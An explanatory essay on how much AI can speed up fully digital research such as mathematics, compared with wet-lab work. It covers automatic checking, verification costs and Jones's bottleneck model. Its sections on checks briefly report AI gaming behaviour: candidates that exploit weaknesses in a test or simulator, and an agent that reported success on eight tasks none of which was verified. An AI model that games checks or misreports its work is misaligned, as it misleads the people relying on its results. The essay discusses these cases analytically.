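# AI in fully digital research: how large the speedups are and whether innovation gains will concentrate there

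## What makes a research field fully digital

Research is fully digital when a computer both produces a possible result and tests it decisively, with no new measurement of the physical world. Pure mathematics and algorithm design are the clearest cases, because proofs and programs are text that another program can check. Most of biology and chemistry falls outside, because someone eventually has to mix, grow, heat or weigh something. The distinction matters more now that AI systems can do much of the work that scientists do at a keyboard. If AI speeds up only that work, fully digital fields should gain more than the rest, which raises the question of how much that would add to innovation as a whole.

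A research pipeline is the sequence of stages from choosing a question to producing a result others can use. A candidate is a proposed result that has not yet been tested, such as a proof, a program or a molecule. An automatic check is a program that accepts or scores a candidate without human judgment. It does this using a specification, an exact statement of the requirements the candidate must meet. A wet lab works with physical samples such as cells, tissues or chemicals.

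### Two projects, stage by stage

Two projects published in early 2026 went through the same stages under very different conditions. In one, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated wet lab run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston, to make protein production cheaper. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes the experiments. The other project settled a number theory question from the long list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) recounts that project almost day by day.

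**Question.** People chose the question in both cases. Staff at Ginkgo and OpenAI brainstormed and chose cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using machinery extracted from cells rather than living cells. Their target was the cost per gram of a fluorescent test protein. Ginkgo's Reshma Shetty told the trade publication R&D World that humans "are still good at picking the scientific questions." In Problem 728, Erdős asked how large a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The website that collects his problems worded this one vaguely, and nobody was sure which version he had meant.

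**Candidate.** AI produced candidates easily in both cases. GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 different mixtures in four copies, and a validation program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. For problem 728, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a proof in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that mechanically verifies every step.

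The projects differ at the testing stage. Ginkgo first had to grow bacteria overnight, ferment them and break them open for their contents, and an outside company had to produce the DNA. Robots then filled each plate, which usually sat at 30 °C for 20 hours, or up to 30 hours when the lab was busy. The readings were also noisy. Early on, copies of the same mixture on the same plate could differ by more than 40%, and staff had to reformulate several stock solutions to bring the typical figure down to 17%. The Lean proof needed no samples, and it needed no repeats because the checker gives the same result for the same proof every time.

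**Revision.** Ginkgo's lab ran six rounds of experiments in six months, the last three of them in two months. Between rounds, staff bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, though most of the suggested enzymes were not for sale. They also switched to a different DNA design and improved the cell extract. On problem 728, Kevin Barreto, who operated the AI systems, announced a first proof on January 4. Participants in the website's forum counted it as a partial result because it answered only one reading of the question. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could cover the reading the participants had agreed on, and by January 6 Aristotle had produced the formal proof.

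**Use.** The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, against $698 for the previous record. Checking whether the recipe works with other equipment or proteins again takes physical experiments. The cheapest mixture gave 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there. When the team tried one of its top mixtures on twelve other proteins, six showed up on a standard gel. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists generalization to other proteins as still to be shown. The proof was easier to reuse. AI systems solved two related Erdős problems on January 10 and 11, and modifications of the same argument settle both. Human reading was slower, since someone had to search the literature for an earlier solution, and Sothanaphan's readable version of the proof is dated January 27.

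Comparing six months with two days is an unfair measure of the gap, because one project searched through some 30,000 mixtures and the other looked for a single theorem. Ginkgo's lab also makes wet-lab work look faster than it usually is, since laboratory robots are still too expensive and inflexible for most academic labs, according to *Beyond the Desk* (2026). And problem 728 was close to known methods. When asked about the proof, the number theorist Carl Pomerance replied that modifying one of his own arguments should give a similar result.

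On harder problems, research that needs no laboratory work can still stall for lack of ideas. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 open Erdős conjectures, selected for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, in 15 and 16 hours, and the other four models settled none. After repeated attempts with bigger budgets, GPT-6 Astra had settled five of the 68, at a total computing cost of over $220,000. Computing power was the only physical constraint on these attempts.

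### Four conditions

A pipeline is fully digital when the object of study is machine-readable, a computer can execute or check the candidates, the check is decisive, and no stage needs a new measurement. Each condition excludes some pipelines that meet the other three.

The question must be machine-readable as well as the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom could use only conjectures that can be stated with the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, or with short additions to it, which excludes part of mathematics. Even for an eligible problem, a correct argument may rely on standard results that Mathlib lacks, and the AI must then prove them in Lean before its proof can pass Lean's check.

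The need to execute or check candidates is easy to overlook because so much scholarship is already on computers. For example, although a work of history is machine-readable, no program can run it.

Decisiveness is the condition that fails most often. Adamczewski and Bloom compare their method with HorizonMath, an earlier benchmark of open problems that accepts a proposed formula if it matches a reference value to many digits. HorizonMath's creators say such formulas are best treated as conjectures until someone proves them. A Lean proof passes only if it proves exactly the stated theorem from a short list of permitted axioms, so the only remaining question is whether the statement was the right one. With such a check, an AI system can be wrong thousands of times and still be useful, because the check rejects the failed proofs. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) says physics has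 no counterpart, because whether an analysis of physics data is correct is a matter of probability and can often be settled only in hindsight.

A serious objection to treating "digital" as the deciding property is that a digital field may have no independent check on its results. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a physical experiment gives an AI system a measurement that does not depend on the system's own confidence, prose or training data, while software-only evaluation can lack such a measurement. If the only judge of a computational result is another language model, the field may produce results quickly without making progress. Ginkgo's plates were slow, but the fluorescence reading would have exposed a bad recipe however persuasive GPT-5's notes were. The speed advantage therefore belongs to fields that have both a digital object of study and a decisive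 way to check results, a smaller set than the fields whose researchers work entirely on computers.

Existing data and simulations can postpone the need for measurement, but they rarely remove it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of health records, which show what occurred together under past conditions but cannot by themselves establish causes. Simulations let researchers intervene freely, but they are approximations, and AI agents are good at finding designs that score well by exploiting a simulator's errors. Tomašev and colleagues would use simulators to filter candidates before the experiment, and would still run the experiment.

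### A scale of fields

Fields meet these conditions to different degrees. The table orders them roughly by how soon the work has to leave the computer.

| Field | Typical candidate | What tests it | What the computer cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics and algorithm design | Proof, algorithm | A proof checker or an exact scoring program | Whether the result matters |
| Software | Program | Test suites, sometimes formal proof | Needs that nobody wrote into the specification |
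| Chip design | Circuit layout | Simulation and design-rule checks | How the manufactured chip behaves |
| Simulation-based science | Model, predicted material | A simulator, then measurements | Whether the simulator is faithful |
| Wet-lab biology and chemistry | Molecule, mixture, protocol | An experiment | Almost everything after the design |

Software comes after mathematics because a program can pass every test and still not do what was intended. Chip design is digital until tape-out, when the finished design goes to the manufacturer, and physical after that. Machine learning research belongs near software. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes stronger automation as more defensible there because experiments are cheap and feedback is fast, though a benchmark score establishes much less than a proof does.

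At the wet-lab end, the time an experiment takes varies widely. Testing a plate of protein mixtures takes a day. Testing a drought-resistant crop takes one or more growing seasons in several climates, and testing a treatment for a chronic disease takes years of patient follow-up. AI can improve the choice of what to test in all three cases, but it cannot shorten the growing season.

*AutoResearch AI* (May 2026), a survey, reaches a similar order by looking instead at which AI research systems exist and how much of the work they do. It grades autonomy from level 0, where humans do everything, to level 4, where AI carries out research without needing people for routine progress. Computational and formal sciences rank highest, followed by physics, chemistry and parts of biology, then medicine and the social sciences. The survey does not grade chip design. Its explanation for the order is close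 to the conditions above, in that code, proofs and datasets are machine-readable, executable, replayable and comparatively easy to verify. The survey found no convincing evidence in any field of level 3, where AI leads the work and humans assist.

The grades are expert judgments about published systems, not measurements of time saved. Computer scientists build most of these systems and may well automate their own work first, which would put computational fields ahead even if biology were equally easy to automate. The ceiling may also be out of date for mathematics, since OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. *AutoResearch AI* also cautions that code that runs or a metric that rises does not show that a finding is important, and this still holds.

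### Three claims that are easy to confuse

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) makes the most direct case that digital fields will change before others. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, imagines a future in which AI does almost all of science's computer-based work to a higher standard than people do, in less time and for less money. Most fields would then be limited by contact with the physical world, and by the need to decide what to study, establish what the evidence supports, and have an institution that answers for the decision. In mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, the problem, the candidate solutions and the decisive checks can all sit inside a computer, so the result of one attempt feeds straight into the next without waiting for an experiment. DeBardeleben therefore expects change to arrive there first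 and thinks it already has, citing among other things a burst of new records in a graph-theory table during 2026.

By contrast, a hypothetical search for a heat- or radiation-proof material is limited by physical work. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions and simulation cuts them to forty, but the program can afford to synthesize only six and has instrument time to test only two. Proposing ten times as many compositions would not increase the number tested.

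DeBardeleben raises the objection that capable AI should also get better at selecting and validating, which would ease those limits too. The reply, which seems right as far as it goes, is that reasoning cannot supply a measurement nobody has made or the authority of an institution. But some of the waiting in laboratory science is waiting for people to think, and that part can shrink. Its size will vary a great deal from one field to another.

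Even if the argument holds, it supports only one of three claims that people tend to run together when they say that AI's gains will concentrate in digital fields:

1. Digital fields speed up *most*: at a given date, AI has multiplied their pace by a larger factor.
2. Digital fields speed up *first*: their whole pipeline accelerates at an earlier date.
3. Digital fields supply *most of the gain* in innovation across the economy.

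*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, by the turbulence researcher Duraisamy, gives illustrative guesses about the size of the speedups. If AI can handle 90% of what slows pure mathematics down, the field could go about ten times as fast. If it can address 30% of what slows commercial aviation down, that field could go at most about 1.4 times as fast, because prototypes, certification and factories would take as long as before. The difference between the two fields follows from the assumed shares, so the estimates are only as reliable as those assumptions.

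AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, transformed a task in biology years before AI was settling open problems in mathematics. Duraisamy notes that a structure could once take an entire doctoral thesis and that AlphaFold needs seconds, after training on data that had taken perhaps 100,000 PhD-years to gather. But AlphaFold accelerated only one stage. The later stages of drug development still had to wait for cells, animals and patients, so the claim that fully digital fields speed up first has to refer to whole pipelines. Laboratory fields may also catch up. Tomašev and colleagues expect formal disciplines to see greater *initial* acceleration, and say that other fields could follow if their validation bottlenecks ease.

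The claim about aggregate innovation is the hardest to establish, because it depends on how much each field matters to the economy as well as on how much it speeds up. As an invented example, suppose mathematics and algorithm design account for 2% of the value of all innovation and become ten times faster, while laboratory and engineering fields account for 60% and become 1.4 times faster. If value rises in step with speed, the digital fields add 18% to the total and the laboratory and engineering fields add 24%. This calculation leaves out how better algorithms help drug designers, which would raise the digital contribution. It also assumes that every extra result finds a use. DeBardeleben warns against that assumption, because a laboratory could run millions of hours of AI work and make little progress if its experiments and reviewers cannot keep up with the output.

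## How automatic checking speeds up research

When an automatic check exists, testing can keep pace with the candidates AI produces, because a program can test thousands of them without a laboratory or a human reader. The check can also help train the next AI model. Both benefits shrink quickly when the check makes mistakes.

### The propose-and-check loop

An AI system proposes a candidate, and a program checks it and returns an error or a score. Lean, a proof checker, reports which step of a proof fails, and a test suite reports which test a program failed. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for searching for programs, scores each program. The AI system uses the result to revise the candidate, and the software keeps the best version so far. This loop repeats until a candidate passes or the money runs out.

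An error message is more useful than a bare rejection because it shows where to look for the problem. A score lets the system build on a candidate that is better than the last one but not yet good enough.

Attempts that do not need each other's results can run at the same time on different machines, each with its own copy of the checker, and they can run all night. Running continuously speeds up research only if results are also checked continuously. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FARS that ran for 228 hours without stopping and wrote 100 papers, one every 2.3 hours. But no program can tell whether a research paper is right, and Kong and colleagues find that AI systems at every stage of research produce plausible output faster than they can show it to be correct.

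### What one verified success costs

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, costs g to generate and costs c to check. Assume that the attempts are independent and that the check is always right. The first success then takes 1/p attempts on average, and every attempt costs g + c whether it succeeds or not. So:

expected cost of one verified success = (g + c) / p

If one candidate in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $1 to generate, a one-cent check brings the average cost per success to $1.01 × 1,000, or $1,010. With a $500 laboratory assay, it is $501 × 1,000, or $501,000. The cost differs by a factor of almost 500 even though the AI system is equally good in both cases.

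Under the same formula, halving the cost of generating a candidate cuts the cost of a digital success from $1,010 to $510, but the cost of a laboratory success only from $501,000 to $500,500. Doubling the success rate halves both costs. Laboratory fields therefore gain far more from AI that chooses better candidates than from AI that produces them more cheaply.

Repeated attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so hard problems take more attempts than the average success rate would predict. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solves competition mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. Based on the measured success rate for each problem, ten tries would solve only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching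 to another model may not help much either, since the success rates of Llama and Google's Gemma-7B on the same problems had a correlation of 0.80.

Suppose half the problems in a field have a success rate of 1 in 100 per attempt and the other half 1 in 10,000. The average success rate is about 1 in 198, but solving a problem takes 5,050 attempts on average, nearly all of them spent on the hard half. If the model can't solve a problem, the cost of trying has no upper limit. Counting failed attempts, the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra settled for Adamczewski and Bloom cost at least $44,000 each.

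### Waiting time

Running tests in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't lower the cost. A thousand one-second checks take 17 minutes on one computer and one second on a thousand computers, at roughly the same total cost. Laboratories can also run tests in parallel. Thirteen of Ginkgo's plates would hold 1,000 mixtures, and a laboratory with enough robots could run them all in about a day, though it would still pay for every test.

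Revision is harder to speed up in this way because each round depends on the results of the one before. Fifty one-second checks add less than a minute to the AI system's thinking time, while fifty 20-hour incubations in sequence take six weeks, even without the other delays at Ginkgo's lab. Fast checks therefore help most when a problem needs many successive corrections, and least when a single large batch would do.

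Once checking takes seconds, the slow stage is usually generating the candidate, as it presumably was for GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems.

### Training on verifiable rewards

Automatic checks can also improve the models themselves. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and is rewarded for the good ones, which makes similar answers more likely in future. When a program checks each answer and assigns the reward, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, games and factual questions that can be checked against a database as suitable domains. For open-ended conversation, developers usually rely on a reward model, a second AI model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

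An automatic check only has to be reliable enough that raising the reward also improves performance on the real task, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A developer with such a check can keep creating practice material until the computing budget runs out, which is a good reason to expect AI to improve fastest in fields where programs can check the answers.

The size of the advantage this gives digital fields depends on how far the new skill carries over to other work. If it carried over completely, a model that practised on mathematics would help a historian as much as a mathematician. Two studies found partial transfer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) reported that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning transferred more to other tasks than models trained to imitate worked solutions, but that some mathematics models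 did not transfer at all. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics damaged other skills less than imitation did, but brought only limited gains outside mathematics.

The most careful comparison is in *Where and What to Reward?* by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026). They kept the training method and the number of prompts fixed and varied only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The table below shows how its scores changed after training on 5,000 competition mathematics problems with an automatic check. The last column shows its scores after training on 5,000 chat prompts with a reward model instead.

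| Test | Before training | Mathematics, automatic check | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 7.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 49.0% |
| Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |

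Training on mathematics greatly improved programming performance, even though the prompts included almost no programming. It did not improve performance on the science questions, and its conversation score was less than half the score from training with the reward model. These results fit the idea that training on problems with checkable answers helps most in fields where answers can be checked.

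The results in the last column don't fit that idea well, though. The chat-trained model was trained without reference answers and still almost matched the model trained with answer checking in mathematics and programming. So at this scale, most of the gain in mathematics did not require checking. The model trained with checking kept a small advantage on the hardest problems, which are closest to research. But these were four-billion-parameter models trained for about three hours, and checking could matter much more or less for the largest models.

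Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two somewhat larger models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks outside mathematics and programming, one improved and the other got worse. A developer who sees mathematics training improve one model's other skills therefore cannot assume it will do the same for another model.

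Cheng and colleagues also found that training often raised the share of problems a model solved on its first attempt but lowered the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a sample of 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. A propose-and-check loop needs only one success, so the loss of variety may hurt it more than the extra accuracy helps. But on BoxNet, a task the untrained Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Large gains of this kind generally appeared where the model had solved few problems before training, which is at least encouraging for open research problems.

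*NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when a system keeps retraining on its own accepted results. If early finds keep getting extra weight, the chance of generating a valid but undiscovered result can shrink exponentially, and the system may never find it. Pulling each new version back toward a fixed starting model prevents this. The analysis uses a model much simpler than a real neural network, but it gives developers a plausible reason to preserve variety deliberately.

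### When the check accepts wrong answers

All the cost calculations so far assume that the check is always right. Rejecting a correct candidate wastes attempts, but accepting a wrong one does more harm because the error ends up among the results.

When few candidates are right, even a check that is correct 99% of the time can accept mostly wrong ones. Suppose 1 candidate in 1,000 is right, and the check accepts every right candidate but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, it accepts all 100 right ones and about 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted candidates are right.

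Generating more candidates does not help. Iyengar derives the chance of ending up with a right answer when a system makes N independent attempts at a problem and submits one of the accepted candidates at random:

chance of success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here a is the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s is the probability that it is accepted. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the chance of success approaches a/s, in this example 0.001 / 0.01099, the same 9%. To raise that limit to 90%, the check would have to accept no more than about 1 in 9,000 wrong candidates.

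The requirement also becomes stricter as a field advances. Once a system has found the easy results, correct candidates become rarer while the rate of false acceptance stays the same, a problem Avestimehr and colleagues call the contamination trap. If the success rate in the example falls to 1 in 10,000, only about 1% of accepted candidates are correct. If the system then retrains on what it accepted, it learns to repeat the errors.

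*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected solution. Human experts then regraded the accepted solutions and found that 28% were wrong on problems that needed two attempts, compared with 49% on problems that needed five to eight. The paper attributes the increase largely to lucky guesses, in which flawed reasoning arrives at the right final answer. An AI judge regrading the same solutions found only about half as many errors as the experts did.

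Adding more AI judges is a less effective remedy than one might hope because the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Taking a majority vote made the accepted answers to those problems less reliable, but it did not do so for a set of science questions. A majority vote lowers reliability when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

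A weak check can still save a lot of money if a decisive one follows it. When a check that wrongly passes 1% of bad candidates comes before the $500 assay, about 11 of every 1,000 candidates reach the laboratory, and the expected cost of a verified success falls from $501,000 to about $6,500. This is the economic case for simulation in laboratory science, and it depends on the simulation not rejecting the one good candidate in each 1,000.

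### Candidates that exploit the check

The 9% figure is based on the assumption that false acceptances are accidental. But a system that searches or trains against a check will also find the check's weaknesses, because a candidate that exploits a weakness gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. For example, if the tests for a sorting program use ten fixed lists, a program that only stores the ten expected outputs will pass every test without being able to sort.

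In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed a benchmark's original tests and ran them on a much larger hidden set. Weaker models more often produced programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a strong model. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten even if computing was free, and for a weak model it was zero if an undetected bug did enough damage.

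Those models are old now, and better ones write fewer fragile programs. But better models are also better at finding gaps in a check, so the tests have to improve too. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI research systems, points out that the reward can be hard to inspect. A developer may compute it from a log that does not match what the agent did, or from outdated copies of web pages. The survey also describes an agent that reported success on all eight of its tasks, though none had been verified.

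### Proofs, tests and stand-in scores

How much room there is for exploitation depends on what the check establishes.

| Kind of check | Example | What a pass establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of correctness | A proof checker | The stated theorem follows from the axioms | The statement is not the one people meant |
| Test on samples of behaviour | A program's test suite | The program worked on the inputs tested | It fails on other inputs |
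| Score that stands in for the goal | A reward model, an AI judge, a simulator's estimate | The candidate scores well | The score rises and the real quality does not |

Only a proof covers every case. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, placed software in the middle in how thoroughly it can be checked automatically, because developers can run the code, but tests check its behavior without examining how it works and cover less than a proof would. When the check is a stand-in score, a candidate can score perfectly and still not do what people wanted.

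One project can involve all of these checks. When AI translates a conjecture into Lean and then proves it, the proof has the strongest kind of support, but the translation has much weaker support. Likewise, an equation that AI fits to experimental data may predict new measurements well without being the true physical law, because other equations may fit equally well. *Autonomous Research Agents* warns that people tend to trust a project's other claims because its best-checked claim is credible.

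The survey also examined what 24 working research systems, most of them in machine learning, make available for checking. Of these, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% report any method for checking whether a result is new. Nine systems use their results to choose the next step, but only one of them, a materials-science platform called CAMEO that predates language-model agents, uses an outside measurement to guide that choice. The sample is small, and a second rater working from abstracts agreed with the first on the level of autonomy only half the time, so the figures on released material are more trustworthy than the classification of how systems choose their next step.

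Without automatic checks, producing papers cheaply mostly shifts the work of checking them to readers. Kong and colleagues cite a system that writes complete papers for about $15 each, far less than it costs to have an expert read one properly. This may be happening even in mathematics, which has the best checks. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) counted 33.5% more entries in the mathematics listings of the preprint server arXiv in January to August 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 16.5% more in physics. The mathematics total was about 12% higher than expected from trends in other fields, and the number of authors with ten or more submissions rose by 170%.

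Nee and colleagues think AI's growing ability to do checkable tasks helps explain the surge. The timing fits, but their data do not show which papers used AI. The data also count preprint submissions, which need not include machine-checked proofs. The increase is therefore weak evidence that mathematicians are proving more results, though it is decent evidence that they are writing more papers.

### Physics data analysis

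Physics data analysis is almost entirely computational, yet it lacks a decisive check. Once a detector has recorded particle collisions, the rest of the work happens on computers, and AI can speed up parts of it. Simulating one collision in full detail takes 1 to 10 seconds, and a comprehensive analysis may need one to ten billion of them, which would take a single processor about 30 to 3,000 years. According to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, generative models can produce simulated collisions a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster.

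Interpreting the data is difficult. Physicists can't see a Higgs boson directly, so they infer a new particle from a statistically significant departure from what existing theory predicts, and they use simulation to calculate that prediction. If the simulation describes the detector badly, or a fast AI substitute loses a correlation that the slow version preserved, the departure may be an artefact. A program that separates interesting collisions from background can also go wrong by learning to recognise a drift in the detector's calibration instead of the physics. It would then score well for the wrong reason, much like the program that memorised its test lists.

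Physicists have a strong but partial way to check an analysis. They can run all of it on simulated data with a known answer and see whether it recovers that answer. This catches mistakes in the procedure but can miss errors in the simulation. At the Large Hadron Collider, with 40 million collisions a second, they can also collect more data and test a result again. Cosmologists have only one universe to observe, so they cannot repeat the experiment. Even at the collider, the detector has microseconds to select which collisions to record, and later analysis cannot recover the ones it discards.

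## How much a whole field can speed up

Automatic checking speeds up the stages of research that a computer can carry out. The other stages continue at their old pace, so the whole field speeds up less than its fastest stage. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, has modeled how much less. In late 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published two studies that help evaluate his model.

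### Tasks and bottlenecks

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines can also do. A laboratory with a fixed budget uses machines for the tasks where they do more per dollar than people, and divides its spending among tasks to make progress as fast as possible. The effect of AI then depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the bottleneck parameter θ, which sets how strongly the slowest tasks hold back overall progress.

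θ determines which kind of average turns the separate tasks into progress:

progress = (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the laboratory's output on a given task. If two equally important tasks have outputs of 1 and 9, the formula gives the ordinary average, 5, when θ = 1. It approaches the geometric mean, 3, as θ approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean, 1.8, when θ = −1. If AI raises the 9 to infinity, the first two averages also become infinite, but the harmonic mean rises only to 2. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, told an audience at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that bottlenecks prevent infinite gains.

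### How high the ceiling is

Suppose AI becomes so productive at its tasks that they cost next to nothing. Progress then speeds up by at most

ceiling = f^(−1/b), with b = θ/(θ − 1)

where f is the share of spending that originally went to tasks AI cannot do. For θ = −1, b is 1/2 and the ceiling is 1/f².

Jones's examples start from statistics showing that labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending and everything else, from computers to buildings, for a third. If every machine in research became infinitely productive while people kept their present tasks, f would be 2/3 and progress would speed up 2.25 times. If machines also took over a quarter of the human tasks, the maximum speedup would be 4 times, and if they took over 90%, it would be 225 times. Even 2.25 is too high, because cleverer AI does not improve a centrifuge or a building. If AI could do only half of what non-labour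 spending covers, the maximum would be 1.44 times.

With bottlenecks this strong, widening the range of tasks AI can do helps far more than making it better at the tasks it already does. Jones calculates that a tenfold speedup requires AI to take over about half of all human research tasks, however intelligent the AI is.

Amdahl's law, an older rule from computer science for the same kind of problem, gives the speedup of a program when only part of it gets faster. The speedup can't exceed 1/f, where f is the share of the original running time taken by the part that doesn't get faster. Duraisamy's guesses for pure mathematics and commercial aviation follow this rule. Jones's ceiling is the square of Amdahl's, so when f is 0.01, Amdahl's ceiling is 100 and Jones's is 10,000.

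| Case | f | Amdahl's law (1/f) | Jones at θ = −1 (1/f²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect machines, people keep all their tasks | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Perfect machines take over a quarter of people's tasks | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Laboratory field, 40% out of AI's reach | 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Perfect machines take over 90% of people's tasks | 0.067 | 15 | 225 |
| Digital field, 5% out of AI's reach | 0.05 | 20 | 400 |

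The extra factor comes from moving money. Take the laboratory field with f = 0.4. Once AI finishes the other stages almost instantly, a project takes 40% of its old time, which is Amdahl's 2.5. But the laboratory also used to spend 60% of its budget on those stages. It can now put that money into the remaining ones, which gives them 2.5 times their old funding. If they go 2.5 times as fast as a result, the whole project goes 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as fast. (At θ = −1, a laboratory that divides its money optimally spends the same share of its budget on a stage as the stage takes of its time, so f can be the same number in both formulas.)

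The speedup is smaller when extra money can't shorten some of the remaining work. A growing season or an incubation takes a fixed time, and running more experiments in parallel doesn't help when each one depends on the last. Suppose half of the remaining 40% has a fixed duration and the laboratory puts all the freed money into the other half. Funding for that half rises from 20% to 80% of the budget, so it takes a quarter of its old time. The project then takes 20% + 5% = 25% of its old time, a speedup of 4. If the whole 40% has a fixed duration, the speedup falls to the 2.5 given by Amdahl's law.

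Jones also takes wages and prices as given, which is reasonable for a single laboratory. If AI freed money in every field at once, laboratories would compete for the same experimenters and instruments, and some of the money would go to higher wages and prices.

AI's productivity is not unlimited either. If AI does its tasks λ times as cheaply as before, the speedup at θ = −1 is

speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/√λ)²

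With λ = 100, the laboratory field speeds up 4.7 times, most of the way to its limit of 6.25, while the digital field speeds up 48 times, far below its limit of 400. Fields with few bottlenecks therefore keep gaining from better and cheaper AI long after the gains in other fields have become small.

All these multiples describe the initial jump. In many fields progress gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so the same research effort produces less later. Jones cites evidence that this holds for economic growth overall and for Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips. Where this happens, later gains from a burst of AI are smaller than the first ones, even in fully digital fields.

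### The evidence on θ

Much depends on θ, but nobody knows it precisely. The main evidence comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated θ separately in hundreds of scientific and technological fields by looking at how results varied with the people on the team. Jones reports that θ was below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median one, which means that a team's results depended more on its weaker members than on its stronger ones.

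This is evidence of bottlenecks, but it concerns colleagues on a team rather than stages of a project. A weak co-author might hold a paper back either more or less than a slow data-cleaning step does. The estimates also come from ordinary differences between researchers, while the ceiling formula applies them to machines infinitely better than people. Jones thinks the same principles carry over and proposes experiments that vary the effort on individual tasks to measure θ directly.

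Jones also argues from history. Statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics does not seem to have sped up tenfold. Telescopes and microscopes improved vastly on the human eye, yet astronomers still don't know what dark matter is. These examples show that a field can gain a far better tool without speeding up much. They are weaker evidence about θ, because the gain could have been too small to notice at quite different values of θ. If calculation took up only 2% of economists' spending when computers arrived, making it free would have raised output by 4% at θ = −1 and by 6% at θ = −1/2.

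The uncertainty about θ matters much more for digital fields. At θ = −1/2, the ceiling is about 16 for a field with f = 0.4 and 8,000 for a digital field with f = 0.05. At θ = −2, the ceilings are 4 and 89. As θ becomes very negative, they fall toward 2.5 and 20, the limits given by Amdahl's law. The digital field has the higher ceiling at all of these values, but the size of its lead is too uncertain to quantify.

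### What scientists use AI for

Applying the model requires knowing which tasks AI can take over in each field. The Anthropic Institute's *How scientists use Claude* (November 2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to identify them. Jones is one of its three lead authors, so the study applies this way of thinking about research rather than testing it independently. Anthropic is also studying its own product.

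The researchers used a language model to sort 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 by field and task, and they surveyed 528 scientists. The sessions came only from individual accounts, according to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study. The task list, SciNet, divides research into 7,262 tasks in 34 fields. When tested on synthetic transcripts with known answers, the model chose the right field 83% of the time and the right task 69% of the time, so the patterns by field are more reliable than the patterns by task.

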